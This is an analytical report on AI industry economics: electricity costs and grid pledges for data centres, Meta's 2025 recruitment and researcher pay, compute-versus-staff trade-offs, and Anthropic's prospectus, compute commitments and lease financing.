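A utility that builds equipment to supply a data centre normally recovers the cost through the rates it charges all its customers. A power station lasts for decades, much longer than the five or six years that the chips it powers last. Consumer advocates worry that households will pay for equipment they don't need, especially if the data centre uses less power than its owner forecast or closes before the utility has recovered the cost.

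Utilities and technology companies reply that a large customer can lower everyone's bills. Much of a utility's spending on poles, wires and plants is fixed, and a customer that buys a lot of power around the clock pays a share of it. This works until the grid runs short of capacity, after which each new customer raises the price for the others.

There is evidence that growing demand for electricity can either restrain prices or raise them. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group, a consultancy, found in 2025 that American states where electricity use grew fastest between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller price rises. In the same year the independent market monitor for PJM attributed to data centres $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion that the region would pay to keep enough plants available in the year from June 2025. PJM sets that price in an auction where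 forecast demand counts as much as present use, so households were partly paying for data centres that did not exist yet. The 2019–2024 data mostly predate these higher costs, and they are a weak guide to what happens when several gigawatts of demand arrive in one region at once.

Companies responded to the complaints with pledges. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to ask utilities for rates high enough to cover what its data centres cost them. Anthropic said in February that it would pay for the grid upgrades its data centres need and offset their effect on consumers' electricity prices. In March seven technology companies, including xAI, signed a pledge at the White House to pay for the new power and grid equipment they need.

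The pledges are voluntary. A company can pay for its own substation, but it can't easily reimburse everyone in a region for a higher auction price unless it also adds as much generating capacity as it uses. The cost to a developer of keeping these promises is modest. A 25% premium on the electricity bill of a one-gigawatt site would be about $150 million a year, less than 2% of the site's yearly cost.

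Colossus 2 has run without the grid, which keeps the cost of plants and lines off other customers' bills. But the company competes with utilities for turbines and gas, and the people of Southaven live with the exhaust and noise.

### Will power limit growth by 2030?

Data centres use about 4–5% of American electricity, and the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, projects that they will use 9–17% by 2030. The United States generates roughly 4,000 terawatt-hours a year, so the projection implies 180 to 500 terawatt-hours of extra annual demand, as much as 25 to 70 one-gigawatt sites would use. The range is wide, and a utility that builds for the top of it may leave its customers paying for plants nobody needs.

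SpaceX's prospectus lists power generation, chip manufacturing and data centre infrastructure as three physical constraints on the growth of AI. People who expect power to limit that growth cite the long queues for grid connections, transformers and turbines, which more money shortens only slowly. Local opposition adds to the delay. Hundreds of residents attended the February hearing on the Southaven plant. Since Judge Brown's ruling, developers elsewhere can't count on a state exemption for turbines on trailers.

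Others expect developers to solve the power problem by spending more. Electricity is such a small part of the cost that an AI company can outbid almost any other customer and afford equipment that a utility would reject as wasteful. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) notes that developers of the largest proposed campuses intend to build and run their own off-grid supply. Colossus 2 went from cleared land to 946 megawatts in about 16 months. Epoch AI finds that the power capacity of the largest single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

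The sites now under construction suggest slower growth. If the IT power of the largest data centre kept doubling every ten months, it would reach about 5 gigawatts by mid-2028. The largest site that Epoch AI tracks for that date, a Microsoft campus in Wisconsin, should have about 2.3 gigawatts. Epoch AI counts only projects on which work has started, so a site that broke ground in 2027 could still be larger, but only if its owner secured power as fast as xAI did.

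Scarce power is more likely to slow growth and make it more expensive than to stop it before 2030. Shortages of memory and chips may limit growth before power does, since Nvidia doesn't expect its supply to catch up with demand before early 2028. In that case, some of the power now on order will go unused until chips arrive.

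## Meta's 2025 recruitment and the pay of researchers

In 2025 Meta owned more accelerators than almost any other company, but its models had fallen behind those of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Llama 4, which it released that April, disappointed many users. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, responded by setting up a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and over the summer he approached researchers at rival developers himself. Journalists reported offers from tens of millions of dollars to more than a billion. Most of these figures come from unnamed sources or from competitors, and Meta disputed several of them.

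### The Scale AI investment

In June 2025 Meta invested about $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, for 49% of its shares. This is the largest and best-documented sum in Meta's recruitment that year. Alexandr Wang, Scale's co-founder and chief executive, moved to Meta to run the new division and brought some of his staff with him.

Meta's $14.3 billion bought almost half of Scale as well as bringing in Wang, though some commentators describe the whole sum as the price of hiring him. Nobody outside the deal can say what Meta would have paid for the shares alone. The shares probably lost some value straight away, because Google and OpenAI, both Scale customers, moved to cut back their work with the company once a rival owned so much of it.

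### Offers to individual researchers

The best-known figure comes from Sam Altman, the head of Meta's competitor OpenAI, who said on a podcast in June 2025 that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million and even more than that in yearly pay. Meta replied that only a small number of leadership posts came with $100 million, and that this was the total package, according to 智东西's *小扎7亿重金挖来，华人AI大牛要离职创业，探索对人类未来至关重要的事* (2026), a Chinese report on a later departure. A signing bonus is paid at the start, while a package adds up several years of salary, bonuses and shares. Altman had a reason to make Meta look desperate, and Meta had a reason to keep future recruits' expectations down. Lucas Beyer, who moved from OpenAI to Meta with two colleagues, wrote that none of them had received a $100 million signing bonus and called the story "fake news".

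News coverage has since presented guesses about who received the money as fact. The headline of the 智东西 report says Meta paid 700 million yuan, or about $100 million, for Jiahui Yu, who had led a team at OpenAI, but the article says only that Yu was very likely one of the people who received such a package.

The largest figure is for Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, whom Meta offered up to $1.5 billion over at least six years, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. That total assumed top bonuses and a strong share price, and a Meta spokesman called the description "inaccurate and ridiculous". Tulloch turned the offer down and joined Meta a few months later on undisclosed pay (凤凰网科技, *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta*, 2026). In November 2026, *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) described him as a researcher whom Meta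 had recruited with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion, which merges the offer he refused with the one he accepted.

| Person | Reported sum | Origin of the figure | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed OpenAI staff | $100 million signing bonuses | Altman | Meta disputed it |
| Matt Deitke | about $250 million over four years | *New York Times*, unnamed people | Joined in 2025 |
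| Ruoming Pang | more than $200 million over several years | Bloomberg, unnamed people | Joined from Apple, has since left |
| Andrew Tulloch | up to $1.5 billion over at least six years | *Wall Street Journal*, unnamed people | Refused, joined later, announced his departure in September 2026 |
| Jiahui Yu | about $100 million | Guess by 智东西 | Joined from OpenAI, left in August 2026 |

None of these sums appears in a public filing, but Meta told investors in July 2025 that pay for technical staff would be the second-largest cause of its rising expenses in 2026, after infrastructure. That confirms that the hiring campaign was expensive, but not any one person's pay.

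### Years and conditions

Meta pays its senior staff mostly in restricted stock units, which are promises to hand over shares on set dates if the employee still works there. Bloomberg reported that some of the large packages also depended on Meta's share price or performance targets. A headline figure is therefore close to the most someone could earn.

Suppose a $100 million package is made up entirely of shares that vest in equal quarterly parts over four years. Someone who leaves after 14 months, as Yu did, has received four of the 16 parts, or $25 million at the original share price. If the price has fallen by a fifth, those shares are worth $20 million. A signing bonus would change this amount, but employers often require people who leave early to pay it back.

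Deitke's reported package would average $62.5 million a year. The *New York Times* reported that he could receive up to $100 million of it in the first year, so Meta apparently accepted more of the risk that he would leave.

### Who stayed and who left

In August 2025 The Decoder (2025) reported that two of Meta's recruits, Avi Verma and Ethan Knight, had left after less than a month. Meta disputed part of this. According to techyes, which reproduces a report from The Verge, a Meta spokesman said that Knight was the only active member of the core team to have left, and that Verma and another recruit, Rishabh Agarwal, had never started. The National CIO Review's *Turnover Hits Meta’s New AI Division as Early Hires Exit* also states that Verma reportedly withdrew before his first day.

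Fortune (2025) reported in June that Meta had hired four OpenAI researchers. One of them, Shengjia Zhao, nearly left Meta too. Four people told reporters that Meta responded by making him chief scientist. Meta said he had held a leading role from the beginning, which, as The Decoder points out, does not contradict the four people's account.

Meta also lost existing staff. The National CIO Review names Bert Maher, who left for Anthropic after twelve years at Meta, where he worked on the widely used AI software PyTorch, and Tony Liu, who managed GPU infrastructure teams. Large offers to newcomers can make existing staff feel underpaid, but there is no evidence that this was why either man left.

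Yu resigned in August 2026, after a year and two months, to start a company. Tulloch announced his departure in September. A person briefed on the matter said that he had waited until Meta launched its new Muse models and assistant (Albergotti, 2026, *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*). Wang was still in charge at that point.

Researchers have also continued to join Meta. Two of the four who left Apple around January 2026 went to Meta, one of them to its superintelligence group, according to Bloomberg's *Apple Loses More AI Researchers and Siri Executive in New Exits* (2026). Luke Metz joined in August, after moving from OpenAI to Thinking Machines Lab and back within about two years (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*).

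Meta's models improved over the same period. Meta has released the Muse family since April 2026, and 凤凰网科技 calls its recent models competitive. But Meta's capital expenditure was about $72 billion in 2025, so it is impossible to say how much of the improvement came from the new people and not the new chips.

### What a better researcher is worth

The offers are easier to understand when compared with a developer's compute budget. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024. If a researcher made that compute 1% more productive, for example by stopping hopeless experiments earlier, the improvement would be worth an extra $50 million of compute every year.

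The table instead gives the improvement a researcher must make to cover the cost of their pay package. The right-hand column assumes that OpenAI spends half of its $50 billion compute budget for 2026 on research, roughly the same share as in 2025.

| Pay per year | Example | Gain needed on $5 billion | Gain needed on $25 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.5 million | OpenAI's average equity award | 0.03% | 0.006% |
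| $25 million | $100 million over four years | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| $62.5 million | $250 million over four years | 1.25% | 0.25% |
| $250 million | $1.5 billion over six years | 5% | 1% |

Research compute has grown so fast that a pay package that took a 5% gain to justify in 2024 takes only a 1% gain in 2026. The total is also modest for Meta. Fifty recruits at $50 million a year each would cost $2.5 billion, about 3.5% of the company's capital expenditure in 2025.

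The calculation gives the most a developer should be willing to pay. It counts only what the researcher adds beyond what a lower-paid colleague would have done, which nobody can measure in advance. It is hard to measure afterwards too, because many people can share the work on one model, as with GPT-4, for which OpenAI credited 284 people. When several companies bid for the same person, the one that most overestimates their value tends to win, so some of the 2025 offers were probably too high even by this calculation.

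In *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), Sherwin Rosen, an economist at the University of Chicago, gave two reasons why a few performers earn so much more than others who are almost as good. Audiences don't regard several mediocre performances as a replacement for an excellent one, and recording and broadcasting let one performer serve a huge audience at little extra cost. The best performers then get both a higher price and a larger market, so small differences in talent lead to large differences in income.

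The compute that an AI researcher directs is comparable to a performer's audience. Suppose one researcher can raise productivity by 1% and another by 0.9%. With equal budgets, the first is worth 11% more. But a developer with $5 billion a year will want the better researcher to lead its main programme. If that programme has $4 billion and the other researcher's has $1 billion, their contributions are worth $40 million and $9 million a year. The comparison is imperfect because an audience can hear who sings better, while an employer learns slowly whether a research decision was right.

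Researchers can claim a large part of the $50 million because few people have run experiments on tens of thousands of chips, and only the few companies that own or rent so many offer that experience. An employer that faced no competition for these researchers could keep most of that sum, however valuable their work.

Much of what a developer learns from its experiments, including what failed, is never published. A rival that hires a researcher who remembers those results can avoid repeating some of the experiments.

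California law makes such moves easy because section 16600 of its Business and Professions Code voids most non-compete clauses. Since 2024 this has applied even if the employee signed the contract in another state. Former employees still may not take code, documents or trade secrets, but they can start work at a competitor the next day, so a developer that wants to keep someone has to outbid its rivals. British courts enforce reasonable restrictions, and *Business Insider* reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had kept some departing staff in Britain from joining rivals for up to a year while continuing to pay them.

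### Equity compensation at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's equity compensation averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across roughly 4,000 people, according to data that OpenAI showed to investors and the *Wall Street Journal* obtained. The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee* reports the *Journal*'s comparison with other technology companies before they listed their shares. Equity compensation equalled 46.2% of OpenAI's revenue, compared with 14.6% at Google, 5.9% at Facebook and an average of about 6% for 18 companies.

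The figures are consistent, since an average of $1.5 million for 4,000 people comes to $6 billion, which is 46% of $13 billion, about OpenAI's revenue that year. CTech describes the resulting dilution of existing shareholders as substantial, but at the $830 billion valuation that Fortune (2026) reports, $6 billion of new shares would reduce their stakes by only about 0.7% a year.

The accounts of OpenAI's British subsidiary are firmer evidence, because the company has to file them. It employed 110 people on average in 2025 and spent £258 million on them, or about £2.3 million each (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). 东方财富网's *OpenAI英国员工去年人均薪酬逾230万英镑 近七成为股权奖励* (2026) reports that this included £87.3 million of wages and £168 million of share awards. Wages alone averaged almost £800,000 per employee. The total per employee had more than doubled in a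 year.

Some of that increase was a response to Meta. In August 2025 OpenAI gave its research and engineering teams one-time bonuses, in some cases worth several million dollars each, according to CTech. It also dropped a rule that new employees had to stay six months before any of their equity vested (Particle.news' *OpenAI Sets Record With $1.5 Million Average Stock Grants Per Employee*). Dropping the rule makes OpenAI a safer choice for recruits with several offers, but it also means they lose less equity if they leave soon after joining.

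Anthropic's prospectus for its planned share listing gives compensation expenses of $1.7 billion for the third quarter of 2026, an average of $106,920 per employee per month, Kabir reports. That implies about 5,300 employees and yearly pay of almost $1.3 million each. The average covers everyone from researchers to salespeople and includes salaries as well as equity, so it isn't comparable with OpenAI's $1.5 million.

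Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the same quarter, or almost $1.9 million per employee. Pay was about 15% of the combined total for pay, compute and infrastructure. Staff made up 29–49% in the estimates for older models, but those estimates did not count inference.

The listing also creates Class E shares, which will go to all employees except the co-founders, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The shares carry votes on a few limited matters, but they pay no dividends and have no claim on the company's value. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that employees who join a competitor lose them.

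Employees who leave for a rival lose their Class E stock but no money, so the rule is a weak defence against an offer of $100 million. Its purpose seems to be control. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust that appoints most of Anthropic's directors. Taking the vote away from anyone who moves to a rival keeps that power among people who still work at Anthropic.

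### Can compute replace researchers?

How far pay can rise depends partly on whether a developer can buy chips instead of hiring people. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is the percentage by which a company raises its compute per researcher when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute. If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and a company can avoid high pay by buying chips. If it is below 1, they are complements, so more compute makes each researcher more valuable and pay should rise with the compute budget.

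Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their main equation is:

ln(research compute / staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute)

The estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers was 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. At that value, a 10% rise in researchers' wages relative to the price of compute would lead a company to use about 28% more compute per researcher.

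Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw compute in the model with the number of experiments near the size of a frontier model that a company could afford, because a useful experiment gets more expensive as frontier models grow. With this change, their estimate of σ was −0.10. The theory does not allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The results differ because a computing operation became far cheaper relative to wages over the decade, while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages.

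The data are too limited to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year. Staff numbers include people who do no research, and many of the wages are estimates from job advertisements and salary websites. The weakest assumption is about research compute, which nobody had measured. Whitfill and Wu set it at one-third of training compute for every company and year, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. Training compute therefore appears on both sides of the second equation, which helps explain why that version fits the data so closely. They acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed.

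They also assume that salary has always been 40% of total pay. In OpenAI's British accounts for 2025, wages were about a third, and if equity's share has been growing, their wage figures are too low for the most recent years. The data end before Meta's recruitment began, so they can't show how developers reacted to the new pay levels.

The $50 million calculation lies between the two results. It assumes that a good researcher's value grows in proportion to the compute budget, as it would if σ were exactly 1.

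### AI spending per researcher

Since 2024 developers have also been able to spend compute on AI agents that do some of the research. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Over 250 working days that is $600,000 a year, or 40% of the average equity award in 2025.

OpenAI's own cost is lower because list prices include its profit margin. If serving the models costs half the list price, OpenAI's cost is $300,000 a year. But the median doesn't reflect how much the heaviest users consume, so the average is probably higher.

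OpenAI pays for this use as compute, so it does not appear in the pay bill. As researchers hand more work to agents, pay will shrink as a share of a developer's spending even if nobody's pay falls. The effect on researchers' pay depends on which tasks agents take over. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research as a range of tasks that complement one another, some of which only people can do. Better AI reduces the share of human-only tasks, but while any remain, they limit progress on the rest. On that model, agents would reduce demand for people whose work they can do and make the remaining human skills more valuable, at least until no human-only tasks remain.

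According to Particle.news, OpenAI told investors in 2025 that it expected equity compensation to rise by about $3 billion a year through 2030. That would take it from $6 billion in 2025 to about $21 billion in 2030. Equity compensation was equal to about 35% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025, and it would be about 10% in 2030 if compute spending reached the $220 billion that the company's plans imply.

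## Anthropic's prospectus and the financing of rented compute

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a prospectus (Form S-1) with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Anthropic filed one on 26 October 2026, amended it several times in November and listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November. Its filings are the fullest official account of how a frontier developer pays for compute, because most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's finances comes from leaked investor documents, and SpaceX's prospectus covers rockets and satellites as well as AI.

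Anthropic owns very little of the hardware it uses and rents the rest from other companies under contracts that run as late as 2045. Its capital expenditure in the first half of 2026 was $482 million, about 3% of its revenue. By Epoch AI's figures, that spending would pay for less than a fifth of the servers and networking in one building at Abilene.

### Revenue, losses and cash

Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of the year. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives the results for the second and third quarters. Subtracting the second-quarter results from the half-year totals gives those for the first quarter.

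| 2026 | Revenue | Compute | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | $4.7 billion | | –$1.7 billion |
| April–June | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | +$1.0 billion |
| July–September | $17.0 billion | nearly $10 billion, with infrastructure | –$0.6 billion |

The net loss for the first half was far larger, at $80.7 billion, but Mowshowitz explains that most of it came from revaluing notes as Anthropic's shares rose. These notes are loans that investors can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends $10 billion through a note that converts into a billion shares, worth $10 each at the time. If the shares rise to $30, the company owes the investor shares worth $30 billion and records a loss of $20 billion, though no cash leaves the company. When the note converts, the debt disappears, and existing shareholders bear the cost because they own a smaller part of the business.

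Anthropic's operating loss for the half-year was $693 million, less than 1% of the net loss. In the third quarter its net loss was a further $23.3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). The operating loss was again tiny by comparison, so the rising share price was probably the main cause of that quarter's net loss too.

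Cash flow is a better guide to whether the business can pay its bills. Anthropic's operations generated $3.93 billion in cash in the first half, which left about $3.4 billion after capital expenditure. A company can have an operating loss and positive cash flow because some expenses, such as shares granted to employees, use no cash.

### The cost of buying compute at short notice

Anthropic attributes the third-quarter loss mainly to a non-cash charge of $2.0 billion for a programme that matches donations and to $5.0 billion of compute rented under short-term contracts. The compute cost significantly more than it would have under contracts lasting several years, though Anthropic has not published the size of the premium. If the premium was 13%, long contracts would have saved about $567 million, the whole operating loss.

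In December 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that a developer has to arrange compute years before it knows how much revenue the compute will bring in. If it orders too little, customers go to competitors, and if it orders too much, it may not be able to pay. He said Anthropic plans for a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it thinks could happen (EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026)).

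A standard model from operations research shows when such caution makes sense. Let *c* be the price of a unit of compute under a long contract and *s* its price at short notice. Committing to one more unit costs *c* whatever happens, but it saves *s* only if demand turns out high enough to need that unit. The cheapest policy is to keep adding units until the two are equal:

s × P(demand exceeds the commitment) = c

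The right commitment therefore depends on the short-notice premium.

| Extra cost of short-notice compute | Cheapest level to commit to |
|---|---|
| 11% | 10th percentile of demand |
| 25% | 20th percentile |
| 50% | 33rd percentile |
| 100% | 50th percentile |

Planning for the 10th percentile of demand is cheapest only if short-notice compute costs about 11% more than committed compute. The model leaves out bankruptcy, which gives a company at risk of it good reason to commit to less than the amount in the table. It also assumes that short-notice compute is always available. When it isn't, the developer loses sales, which is a reason to commit to more. Demand for Anthropic's services grew far beyond a cautious forecast in 2026, and the company's third-quarter loss is partly a result of its caution. It has since made much larger commitments.

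### How large the commitments are

Published totals for Anthropic's commitments rose from $518 billion to more than $900 billion within two months. The lowest comes from a confidential version of the prospectus that Reuters saw in September, and KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* lists its parts:

| Partner | Amount | Period | Can Anthropic cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|
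| Broadcom (chip leases) | $161.2 billion | | largely not |
| Google | $111.1 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | no, it pays any shortfall |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | no, on similar terms |
| SpaceX (xAI) | up to $84.5 billion | to 2029 | mostly, with 90 days' notice |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | only if Microsoft breaches the contract |
| AMD | more than $20 billion | | |

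The six sums add up to $518 billion. The four contracts that Anthropic can't easily leave make up $414 billion of that, which matches its statement that about 80% is non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. Reuters reported $518 billion as the least Anthropic expected to spend, but the total includes the SpaceX contract at its maximum.

The October prospectus left the overall total blank, so readers had to add up the contracts themselves, and their totals depended on which ones they included. A figure of about $630 billion circulated, and Mowshowitz arrived at roughly $800 billion. In the amendment of 2 November, Anthropic gave a total of $895.4 billion, including contracts signed after the end of September. It raised the figure to $900.9 billion on 10 November.

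Larger cloud contracts account for little of the increase. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that the Google and Microsoft commitments together grew by about $24 billion, to $121.3 billion and $44.9 billion. Most of the rest must come from other partners or from deals missing from the September list. Some of it is probably rent on buildings, since payments continue until 2045 and the longest of the three cloud contracts ends in 2036.

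Of the $895.4 billion, $213.8 billion is subject to termination rights or to conditions that have not yet been met (Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026)). That leaves about $682 billion, or 76%, that Anthropic has to pay. The share is slightly lower than in September, but the amount is more than 50% larger. Anthropic also expects to pay $150–175 billion for compute not included in the total, so its full plans exceed $1 trillion.

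Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months from the end of September 2026 and expects to incur a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. The first year's payments slightly exceed a year of revenue at the third-quarter rate, which would be $68 billion. The average over the following three and a quarter years is about $117 billion a year. Compute took 48% of revenue in the second quarter, and compute and infrastructure together took 59% in the third. To keep compute within that range, Anthropic would need revenue to average $200–240 billion a year over the later period, three to three and a half times the third-quarter rate.

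### Four ways to rent

The contracts with Google and Amazon are take-or-pay, meaning that Anthropic must pay a minimum amount even if it uses less. Google's minimum averages about $16.5 billion a year and Amazon's $11 billion. Sean points out that Anthropic pays only as the cloud companies deliver the capacity, so a late data centre delays its payments as well as its compute. Microsoft's contract began in November 2026 and averages about $7 billion a year, if its dates have not changed since September.

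All three of these suppliers sell AI models that compete with Claude. Google also owns about 14% of Anthropic, and its contract limits the stake to 15%, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic warns investors that companies that are its shareholders, suppliers and distributors, and also its rivals, may have interests that are not "fully aligned" with its own. Anthropic has little choice but to rent from them, because few other companies could supply so much compute.

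Anthropic's arrangement with SpaceX is much looser, since either side can end it with 90 days' notice. According to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at the two Memphis sites. Three years at that price would cost $45 billion, so the $84.5 billion that Anthropic reported in September suggests that the companies have since enlarged the deal. At the original price, the notice period limits Anthropic's commitment to about $3.75 billion at any time, but Anthropic could lose the capacity just as quickly. A court order against the Southaven turbines would also affect its supply.

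In its newest arrangements, Anthropic leases chips separately from the buildings that house them. It told investors that it is moving from relying only on cloud companies towards dedicated data centres and chips that it leases directly. The largest lease is a five-year, $125.2 billion contract with Broadcom for Google's TPUs, which Broadcom helps design. The first of this capacity is due in 2027.

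By leasing chips directly, Anthropic avoids paying a cloud company's profit margin. But it must find a building with power and keep the machines running, and it can't return the chips if demand is lower than expected. It therefore takes on many of an owner's risks without having to raise the money to buy the chips.

### Broadcom's notes

Broadcom has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion of the rent on $125 billion of chips. According to Rijo, an Anthropic subsidiary owes Broadcom a fee each quarter for the chips, and Anthropic can settle part of it with a note, which is a promise to pay later. Anthropic never receives any cash from the loan. The note carries 9% interest a year, which is added to the debt each quarter. The rate is 13% for notes issued during what the contract calls a breach period.

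Interest of 2.25% a quarter compounds to 9.3% a year. If Anthropic left a note unpaid for five years, it would owe $156 for every $100 of rent, or $190 at the higher rate. If it used the whole facility evenly over a five-year lease, issuing $2.1 billion of notes every quarter, it would owe about $52 billion at the end, including $10 billion of interest. It would have kept $42 billion of cash during its years of fastest growth, which is valuable if revenue rises as planned.

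The notes can also convert into Anthropic shares, so Broadcom may become a shareholder instead of a lender. Reuters reports in KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips* that Anthropic did not expect to issue any notes before its share sale. Anthropic had already put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit in April.

This source of money could become unavailable when Anthropic most needs it. The company warned that certain defaults could make much of its lease debt due immediately and limit its use of the notes to pay that debt. Money from other partners also comes with conditions. Google promised in April to invest up to $40 billion more, but $30 billion of it depends on milestones, including revenue targets. Amazon's investments depend partly on how much capacity arrives. If revenue falls short, Anthropic could have less money from suppliers to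 meet the same fixed payments.

### Lending against Anthropic's leases

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes the financing of one earlier group of TPUs, with more than a gigawatt of capacity, that Anthropic leases. Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo led a group that committed $34.5 billion to AI XPV Platform, a company set up solely for this deal. AI XPV buys the racks in about 16 stages as they arrive and leases them to Anthropic for five years. It uses the rent to repay its lenders, who can claim the racks if the rent stops.

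The debt consists of A1, A2 and B notes. Holders of the A1 and A2 notes are repaid before holders of the B notes, and Broadcom guarantees most of what the A1 and A2 holders could lose.

| Notes | Amount | Interest | Broadcom's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | no |

Broadcom's promise is worth at most 2.75 percentage points to lenders, because the gap between A2 and B also reflects that A2 holders are repaid first. Broadcom's notes to Anthropic carry a higher rate than the riskiest part of this debt. A plausible reason is that Broadcom has to wait for its interest, whereas AI XPV's lenders receive payments from the start.

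The price trend for chips gives an idea of what the lenders' collateral is worth. The table assumes that the debt equals the price of the racks, that AI XPV repays it in five equal payments at 7% interest, and that the racks lose 28% of their value a year, as Cottier and colleagues' findings imply.

| Years after delivery | Debt outstanding | Value of the racks | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $28.5 billion | $24.8 billion | $3.7 billion |
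| 2 | $22.1 billion | $17.9 billion | $4.2 billion |
| 3 | $15.2 billion | $12.9 billion | $2.3 billion |
| 4 | $7.9 billion | $9.3 billion | none |

On these assumptions, the racks are worth slightly less than the debt for about three years. If Anthropic defaulted in an otherwise healthy market, the B lenders would take most of the loss and Broadcom would pay little. But Anthropic would be most likely to default when demand for AI had collapsed, and there would then be little demand for the racks either. If they sold after one year for half the value in the table, the shortfall would be $16 billion, and Broadcom would have to cover most of it. Its guarantee reportedly goes up to $29 billion.

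Anthropic has used a similar arrangement for the buildings. Five project companies have borrowed $15.2 billion to build data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of IT power. Fluidstack, a cloud company, rents the finished buildings and supplies the capacity to Anthropic. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google covers part of the loss.

Lake Mariner is the best documented of the five sites. Its developer, TeraWulf, has promised to pay for completing the buildings, and Fluidstack has signed a ten-year lease with two possible five-year extensions. If Fluidstack misses rent, Google can either pay it and take over the lease, or pay a fee that goes towards the debt. In exchange, Google received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares. Lenders still charge 7.75%, more than on AI XPV's guaranteed notes, probably because construction could run late and Google's promise has limits.

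The amount borrowed ranges from $7.7 million per megawatt at Abernathy to about $13.3 million at River Bend and Meridian Arc. The higher figure exceeds Epoch AI's estimate of $12 million per megawatt for building a typical site, including land and utility connections. Either those two sites are unusually expensive, or their owners borrowed almost the entire cost.

### The share sale

In November Anthropic also raised money that it doesn't have to repay. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78. Because demand was strong, Anthropic and the selling shareholders were able to offer 980 million at $83, raising $81.3 billion. That beat the IPO record of $75 billion, which SpaceX set in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The underwriters, the banks that managed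 the sale, then bought another 147 million shares, bringing the total to $93.5 billion, of which Anthropic received $91.6 billion before fees (Anthropic (2026)).

Anthropic's shares closed at just over $97 on their first day, 17% above the IPO price, although US stock indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). If Anthropic had sold them at the closing price, it would have received roughly $15 billion more.

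Seven suppliers bought another $26.0 billion of shares at $83 each: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and a subsidiary of TSMC. These shares carry no votes except where the law requires them. Between them, the companies make Anthropic's chips and memory and rent it data centres, so they will get much of their investment back as sales. The $26.0 billion equals 37% of the payments Anthropic owes in the first 12 months.

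Mowshowitz calculated from the October filing that Anthropic had raised $141 billion in total and still had $131 billion. With the two share sales, the company has about $249 billion before fees, enough to cover more than half of the commitments it expects to incur by 2030.

### The cloud companies' own bills

Anthropic can keep its capital expenditure low because the companies it rents compute from spend so much. Epoch AI found that the largest cloud companies' capital expenditure was growing by about 70% a year and their operating cash flow by 23%. At those rates, capital expenditure as a share of cash flow rises by 38% a year. A company that spends two-thirds of its cash flow on capital expenditure would be spending all of it after 15 months.

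Capital expenditure should have caught up with operating cash flow in about the third quarter of 2026, but growth rates alone cannot establish that it did. Van Nieuwerburgh forecasts that, for 2026 as a whole, capital expenditure at five of these companies will exceed both $800 billion and their operating cash flow. If he is right, spending must exceed cash flow in at least one quarter, most likely a later one because spending is growing faster. TrendForce's larger total of $957 billion covers nine companies and is not all for AI.

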